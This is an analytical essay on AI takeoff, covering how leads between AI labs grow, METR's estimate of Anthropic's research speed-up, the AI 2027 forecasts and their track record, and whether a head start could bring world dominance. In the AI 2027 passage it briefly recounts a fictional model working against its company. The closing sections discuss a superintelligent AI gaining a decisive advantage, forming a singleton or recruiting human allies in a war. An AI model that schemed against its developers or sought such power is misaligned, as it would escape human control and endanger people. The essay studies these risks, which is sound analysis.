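### Rivals with fewer chips

The calculations so far assume that the follower progresses as fast as the leader, only later. A follower with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so it falls further behind. By Davidson and Houlden's formula for the pace of research, a developer with half the leader's chips progresses 57% as fast at the same level of software. Progress that takes the leader six months takes this rival ten and a half, so a three-month lead grows to about seven and a half months.

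With a tenth of the chips, the same stretch takes a little over three years. But this rival was presumably also slower before AI took over the research, and followers have so far kept up with help from other people's discoveries. The formula shows how far they would fall behind without that help.

Rivals could also use the leader's own AI to catch up. The economist Parker Whitfill notes that if OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a rival with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9. The rival would get ahead without having paid to develop the earlier models. People who replied to Whitfill expected the leading companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell weaker or more specialized ones. If AI progressed at ten times its recent pace, selling each model three months late would leave customers behind by as much progress as recently took 2.5 years.

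A lead can also grow when knowledge leaks and AI doesn't improve itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. When neither chips nor capital are scarce, and ignoring any temporary head start, the gaps change like this:

change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

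change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI. A negative λ means a gap fades by itself, as when the follower copies the leader. If λ is −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is the effect of better technology on use. Even if both λs are negative, the gaps grow whenever βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂.

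But crossing that line may have little effect for a long time. With both λs at −0.14 and β and ρ at 0.15, the gaps grow by only 1% a year. They double within about two years only if β and ρ are near 0.5. Sytsma also measures gaps in level instead of time, the distinction Kokotajlo had missed, so a widening gap in this model doesn't mean that the follower needs longer to catch up.

A lead of a few months can grow into several years of progress over equally equipped rivals only if research becomes many times faster, the leader keeps both its methods and its best model to itself, and the software stays well short of its limits for as long as the advantage is supposed to last. The lead can shrink to days or weeks if the speed-up comes mainly from public research, or if a rival steals the model and has the chips to run it. The leader could also give up its lead by choosing to pause. If research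 runs at ten times the recent pace, a developer that stops for three months to check whether its AI is safe loses a lead worth 2.5 years of progress at the recent pace to a rival that carries on.

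## Is AI already speeding up research at some labs more than at others?

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its progress. The difference between the leading labs is probably smaller than these statements suggest, because the companies measured different things and OpenAI's public models kept up with Anthropic's throughout the year.

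Differences between labs matter because a lab's lead grows when its research speeds up before its rivals' does. Suppose two labs are level and one starts to progress twice as fast. After six months it has made a year's progress at the old pace, and its rival needs another six months to reach the same point. If both double their pace at the same time, they stay level.

METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Over the same six months, a lab working 1.3 times as fast as its rival would gain a lead of less than two months, while one working three times as fast would gain a lead of a year.

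### Inside Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

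The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Anthropic's calculations in spring 2026 fit that reading. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend.

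METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against one explanation Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), that the speed-up came from a one-off rise in Anthropic's training compute. People are still essential because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

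The result also depends on which period counts as normal. METR's comparison period starts six months before reasoning models appeared, when the best scores on Epoch AI's index were rising by only six points a year. They then rose by 14 points a year, so the average over METR's 19 months was about 11.5. A lab whose scores followed this path and kept rising by 14 points a year would seem to have sped up by 22%, even if AI had done none of the research. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

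Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that persuaded METR, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders cannot check it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data.

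### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

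In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research much faster, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

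In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's research has already doubled in speed. A lab whose research is 1.5 times as fast as before, and which expects to reach double soon, could make the same announcement. The policy also sets a higher bar than METR's comparison because it uses the fastest earlier rate instead of an average. For example, a rate 1.9 times an average of 11.5 points a year is only about 1.6 times a sustained rate of 14 points a year.

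### Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

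The speed-up could be small or large even though 88% of changes needed a human. If the other 12% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, engineers would finish their work only 14% faster. But a change counts as needing a human whether it took an engineer all day or a single typed instruction. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem would also count, since one researcher gave the agents occasional short instructions.

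Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said six weeks after Gemini 4 Argon came out that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs without people.

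This statement and the October report could both be true, although they seem to conflict. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. AI can also contribute a lot to progress that continues at a steady pace, if progress would otherwise have slowed. For example, if improvements have become so hard to find that people working without AI would manage only 70% of their former pace, and AI makes up the other 30%, the capability index keeps rising at the old rate. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

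### OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the length of tasks its models can handle in the company's own work, and Naam compared them with METR's chart. OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to the pace of its research, because handling longer tasks speeds up research only if those tasks were slowing the researchers down.

The available estimates of OpenAI's speed-up come from outsiders. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Greenblatt also expected Anthropic's speed-up to be larger, because its best internal models were more useful for engineering. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted this because, in the reader's experience, OpenAI's public models were better at difficult engineering and mathematics,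 and Claude's main advantage was that it worked for longer without stopping.

### Code, staff time and capability

An AI company can report a large or a small speed-up from the same research, depending on what it counts. Anthropic's code output had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In July Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this meant for its researchers, a conclusion that some of Kwa's colleagues dispute. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the remaining work is equally important and no faster than before, a standard economic formula gives

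speed-up of researchers = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated speedup drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI mostly speeds up the less important code. It could also be lower because AI-written code may be wordier. If half of all the code were now unnecessary, useful output would have risen only fourfold, and researchers would be working twice as fast.

Researchers also need experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. If staff and experiments matter equally, and algorithms used to supply half of all progress with computing power supplying the rest, the eightfold increase in code shrinks like this:

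| Quantity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Code written | 8 times |
| Work done by researchers | 2.8 times |
| Discovery of better algorithms | 1.7 times |
| Growth in overall capability | 1.3 times |

A company in this position could truthfully say both that AI writes most of its code and that its capability index has stayed close to the trend.

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that progress is twice as fast to how much faster researchers must be working. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find, and this happens sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be around tenfold after several months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

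Cotra's tenfold figure is more than three times Kwa's. Part of the gap could be because AI became more capable between the second quarter and October, and because it may help with much more than code. But the gap is also some reason to suspect that Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate how much its research has sped up.

Employees' own reports of their productivity cannot settle whether AI is speeding up research at some labs more than at others. After Anthropic reported that its employees felt four times as productive with Mythos Preview, Redwood Research asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had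 framed the questions.

Speed-ups have also become hard to measure by experiment. METR timed software developers with and without AI and measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. It thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expect AI to help a great deal are less willing to take part, and some participants leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI.

### How the AI Futures Project estimates the speed-up

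The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, combined this conflicting evidence in a mid-2026 update that estimates how many times faster engineers at the leading companies write software with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2. METR's trials gave a minimum of about 1.04, Anthropic's April survey averaged 4, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole.

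The forecasters also need to know how fast the speed-up is growing. They first subtract 1 from it, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help. In Anthropic's surveys the speed-up went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Part of that rise reflects the unusual strength of Mythos Preview, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The group then puts these estimates into a larger model of AI progress, which also includes the supply of human labour and computing power.

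Consistent exaggeration does not affect the growth rate. If engineers always report twice the extra speed they really get, the true figure still rose 12-fold, from 0.125 to 1.5. A bigger weakness for comparing labs is that both survey results come from Anthropic. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November also relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single lab.

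### Has Anthropic pulled away?

If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, it would have gained well over ten ECI points on its rivals within a year, but its public models gained less. They went from nearly six points behind OpenAI's in April 2026 to roughly level in June, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 later scored two points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's unreleased models could account for some of the missing points, since METR's data include them and Epoch AI's public scores do not. But OpenAI has unreleased models too. Both companies' internal systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and neither seemed far ahead of the other.

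More likely, OpenAI's research sped up as well, and some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. If a lab starts six points behind a frontier that rises 14 points a year and catches up in one year, it gains 20 points that year. Its progress looks unusually fast even if the frontier has not sped up.

METR's other calculation, which included models from all developers, also suggests a smaller speed-up, of 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, Anthropic's true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. In the second, Anthropic could be further ahead of its rivals than public scores suggest.

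AI is probably speeding up research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps somewhat more at Anthropic. Google's progress may have sped up less, but we can't tell how much less from its October report, because Google and Anthropic each measure capability with their own internal index.

### Comparable data

A fair comparison would test each lab's best models, including unreleased ones, on the same private benchmarks, and would date each model from when the lab's researchers first used it. It would also measure every lab's earlier progress over the same period. An evaluator would need to know how much computing power each lab used for training and experiments to separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips.

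Labs could report the hours of human work behind each change to their code, which would be more informative than reporting whether a person was involved. They could also run trials that randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR suggests short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers avoid the tasks they would have to do without AI.

A single evaluator could examine each lab's data privately and publish one speed-up figure per lab, so the labs would not have to show their data to one another. METR has already done this at Anthropic, which let it publish the result while keeping the methods secret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research also ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, though its purpose was to test how the company monitors its AI agents.

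## What have forecasters said about the gap, and how have they fared?

The best-known forecast of the next few years overestimated how far the leading American AI company would be ahead of its American rivals, but was roughly right about China. No AI yet matches the best experts at nearly all tasks, so nobody can check the forecasts of how quickly AI will go from matching them to far surpassing them, or of whether one project will then dominate.

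A forecast of how long takeoff will last, how far ahead of its rivals the leader will be, or whether one project will dominate is little guide to the other two. Someone who expects a one-year takeoff may think the leader will be a week ahead of its rivals during that year, or ten months. A close race could also end with one project dominating, if a lead of a few weeks were enough.

### The race in *AI 2027*

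*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind it. In mid-2026 DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind, mainly because China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

*AI 2027* uses that year because its authors considered it the single most likely one, though their median dates were later. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower.

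| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

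To date each step, the authors estimated how long people would need for it without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. They thought people would need about 3.5 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the start of this step and by 25 at the end, and the multiplier rises exponentially in between. The step therefore takes

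3.5 years × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.35 years,

or about four months. The story allows five.

When the steps are this short, a lag of a few months means a very large gap in capability. If rivals follow OpenBrain's path after a fixed delay, a rival nine months behind will have only just built a superhuman coder when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December. A rival three months behind will have a superhuman AI researcher, and a rival one month behind will have an AI vastly better than any human at AI research.

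*AI 2027* imagines that in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the model that the American company OpenBrain is using for its research. By August, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has half as much computing power. DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. DeepCent would therefore need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's August level, unless its own research sped up further.

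The plot depends on those two months. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is working against the company and asks to shelve it. The company hesitates because a pause could let DeepCent take the lead. OpenBrain is now making a year of algorithmic progress every week, so two months equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on. In the other, it slows down and has lost its lead by December. It still has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, because the US government has made the trailing American companies sell it most of their chips.

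If OpenBrain had been two years ahead, it could have stopped for months to examine its model with little risk of losing first place. If its American rivals had been only a few weeks behind, a pause could have let one of them overtake it before DeepCent did. The scenario's outcome therefore depends as much on its assumptions about leads as on its better-known assumptions about dates.

### How the race has gone

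In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They concluded that the race was closer than they had predicted, with the top American companies 0 to 2 months apart.

The size of this error depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, rivals have typically taken about 90 days to match the best public model, and that lag is at the bottom of the scenario's range. But the scenario had one company staying ahead, while the actual leader has changed several times.

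A reader of the grading complained that it didn't name the leading company, and doubted that there was one, since different companies were ahead in different areas. This description fit OpenAI and Anthropic by autumn 2026, when OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering.

In the scenario, OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself for months. The same reader thought that real customers were getting the best coding models about a month after the companies' own staff, and one of the graders agreed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. Since the grading, the real delay has moved closer to the scenario's. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and most customers waited two months for a model of the same class.

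The forecast for China has done better. In mid-2026 the forecasters considered a six-month lag basically right. Epoch AI's index showed a lag of about four months, which they suspected was too low, and the US government's tests of two Chinese models that year showed lags of six and eight months. But the scenario also had China merging its companies' AI research into a national project during 2026, and the forecasters had seen no sign of this by the summer. Without such a merger, no Chinese company would have as large a share of the country's chips as DeepCent has in the scenario.

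Overall AI progress was slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace through 2025, then raised the estimate to about 75% in a July 2026 note. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to three quarters as much progress as it would in the scenario.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's forecasting method at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the takeoff from the "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

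In this model, research effort is the number of experiments a developer can run multiplied by its "research taste", or skill at choosing them. If S is the efficiency of AI software, then

growth rate of S ∝ research effort × S^(−β)

where β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Suppose research taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, research taste then grows in proportion to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, better taste alone makes progress accelerate. If it is smaller, progress slows down unless the developer gets more chips.

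With Lifland's settings, there was a 38% chance that m would be greater than β. The median simulation took five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own forecast was two years, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and its effects on the wider economy. Since Lifland cut the model's median by more than half, the model is weak support for the two-year figure, which is mostly Lifland's judgment.

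| Date of forecast | Time from automated coding to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9 months, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | 5 years, in the median simulation with Lifland's settings |
| February 2026 | About 1 year (Kokotajlo) or 2 years (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Slightly shorter for Kokotajlo |
| Mid-2026 | Somewhat longer in the model, which now included the time needed to train new AIs |

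The forecasters changed their expected dates for automated coding much more. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

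The group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is close to when AI first becomes superhuman in the broad sense. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2035.

By November the group had changed its mind. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They therefore see a good chance that AI will go from automating AI research to matching top experts at nearly everything within a year.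 Going far beyond those experts would take more time.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

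Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. If the total speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. That is close to the 1.2 the forecasters assumed for May in one of their calculations, and they would have had much less reason to move their dates.

The forecasters' expected dates have moved by years in both directions, while Kokotajlo's estimate of takeoff length, the time from automated coding to superintelligence, has stayed at about one year and Lifland's at about two. Forecasters can keep checking their dates against new models and benchmark scores, but nobody can measure takeoff length before automated coding arrives, so the steadiness of these estimates isn't evidence that they are right.

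### What surveys found

Katja Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts asked about the period after AI outperforms humans. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of that point (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

Technological progress could become ten times as fast with a dozen equal developers or with one that leads the others, so the result doesn't show that most experts expect one developer to get far ahead. A respondent who expected rapid progress could also have thought that AI would remain only slightly better than people, and that most of the progress would come from millions of copies working at once.

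The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Later panels have given similar dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both assuming that this happens this century.

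These dates are about 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's, even though beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching a top expert. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate, which may explain a little of the difference. We also can't infer the length of the takeoff from a median date, since a forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2050 might expect superintelligence a month or decades later.

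Forecasting records on shorter-term questions don't clearly favour optimists or sceptics about AI progress. In a survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents predicted that the top score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark score but came close on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

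Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in August 2021, has proved more accurate than most forecasts. He predicted that models would reason in written steps, that the US would restrict chip exports and that training runs would cost $100 million. These successes are good evidence that he understands how AI develops while people do the research, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI takes over the research.

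### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Christiano predicted that slightly weaker systems would come before each powerful one, and most of the evidence up to late 2026 fits his prediction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and several training runs were much larger than GPT-4's. But progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

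Greenblatt had thought AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was about two and a quarter hours, nearly two doublings short. The doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR now puts it at around 110. Progress has sped up a great deal over several years, but each new model has still been fairly close to the last.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one question where both gave numbers. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

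Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and the famous problems that AI solved in 2026 are further evidence of this. But the bet is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view. Yudkowsky gave the result about twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought their views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, before considering any other evidence.

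Yudkowsky's forecast of a single project leaving everyone else behind doesn't match the race so far. AI helps to improve AI, as he expected, but this happens inside large companies that also need thousands of people and enormous data centres. At least two of those companies are close to the frontier at any time. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that his forecast was about an AI able to redesign itself without much human help, which doesn't exist yet.

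Hanson was right that developers would copy one another and that no team would quickly get ahead of the world economy. Distillation, published methods and staff moving between companies have all helped followers. He was less right about how widely innovation would spread. He expected many separate innovations from many organizations, but only three companies have produced the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 appeared, and their general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and find security flaws.

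### Forecasts that only later events can test

The AI Futures Project's dates would leave little time for Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If output grows by 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years.

A takeoff could still be fast in capability and slow by Christiano's definition. AI might far surpass every human scientist in 2028 while factories, power plants and customers took years to use its ideas. Rendall and colleagues mention such delays as one reason some sceptics doubt that economic growth will speed up so much. The economy could then take four years to double after superintelligence arrived, and Christiano's forecast would be correct even though people had very little warning.

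The leads of the past three years don't show what happens to a lead once AI does the research. If two companies automate their research a month apart, the best test will be whether the second still reaches each later level a month after the first. A longer delay would favour Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a shorter one would favour Hanson and Christiano. Outsiders might not learn the result until much later, because they would need to know what each company's unreleased models could do.

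Forecasts of domination are even harder to test in advance. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, if developers succeed in controlling superintelligence, power ends up by default with a few dozen technology executives and US officials at most. The close race in 2026 makes it less likely that one company would dominate alone, but doesn't rule out a small group of companies and officials doing so together. Lifland thinks the US leads China, but by far less time than the many years of slowdown he believes are needed to make the risks of superintelligence very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

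## Could a head start of months become lasting dominance?

A head start of a few months probably wouldn't bring lasting dominance unless AI made military technology advance many times faster than it does now and rivals failed to react in time. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't gain control of the Soviet Union.

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the whole world, but might not use that advantage. If it did, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He thought a superintelligent AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to create one. A member of Katja Grace's reading group suggested this might be because people would probably refuse an even gamble between ruling the world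 and being destroyed, while an AI that didn't mind risk might accept it.

Very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone lasting dominance. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity while working for many different owners with no common plan. When a company sells a new technology, its use is usually spread among many owners in this way. A developer could therefore have an AI far better than the best humans and still have no strategic advantage, because its customers use the same AI.

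### What a leader would need

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI has to improve the leader's military abilities extremely quickly, or rivals could use their own projects to keep up. AI also has to stop nuclear-armed rivals from credibly threatening to retaliate.

The nuclear condition is very hard to meet, because one surviving weapon can destroy a city. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of destroying all 300, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four. Missile defences might stop the survivors, but they would have to work the first time anyone used them in a real nuclear war.

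Dominance also requires a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI capability as numbered levels. A country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, reaching level 30 first is worth little unless the rival is far behind.

Members of Grace's group disagreed about whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires show that a small force can have a decisive advantage. A few hundred Spaniards with better weapons brought down two empires of millions. But the Spanish also carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and many of the empires' local enemies joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. The conquests are still poor evidence about short leads, because Spain's advantage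 in steel, guns and ships had built up over centuries.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Leads between great powers have been much shorter. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers in some historical examples. Four well-known Cold War races fall within that range.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
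| Nuclear bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

The nuclear bomb gave the United States a great deal of power over a country it was already defeating. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the American monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. It also didn't persuade the Soviet government to accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations, where communist countries were in the minority.

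One member of Grace's group thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had good air defences, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States had at most a few dozen bombs at the end of 1947. By the time the United States had several hundred, the Soviet Union had tested one too.

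Nobody can know how a war during the American nuclear monopoly would have ended. But the monopoly shows that a decisive advantage requires more than inventing a weapon first. The leader also has to produce enough of the weapon, deliver it and be willing to use it before the lead runs out. Grace adds that the United States was already a large part of the world economy. A small group inside the nuclear project would have found it much harder to take power for itself.

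### Ten thousand times as productive

Christiano's main argument against a decisive advantage is that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so the world normally overtakes it. The group also has good reason to sell its technology, which is more useful the more widely people use it.

In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the team's budget starts at one part in 100,000 of it. A 10,000-fold increase would take the team to $10 trillion, which Christiano accepted was still a modest fraction of the total. A 1,000-fold increase would take it to $1 trillion, less than the world spends on its militaries.

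Today's leading developers start from a much larger base. Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year on computing power alone. The company would need to become 250 times as productive to reach $10 trillion, or 25 times as productive to reach $1 trillion. These increases are much smaller than Christiano's, but they would have to apply to everything the company needs. AI that made software research 25 times as fast wouldn't make a shipyard or a power station 25 times as productive.

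A reader called diegocaleiro replied that a project might dominate without outproducing the world, by controlling a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. A project could also steal wealth faster than the world economy created it, or weaken its opponents by destroying their ability to work together. The Italian mafia, for instance, has run legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted the rest.

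Christiano answered that a thief has to be better at theft than the rest of the world is at preventing it. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, because war takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought a government would be much more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company would be to get away with stealing the world's. He conceded that an AI might do well in a war against a completely unprepared world, but doubted that the world would still be unprepared when human-level AI looked close.

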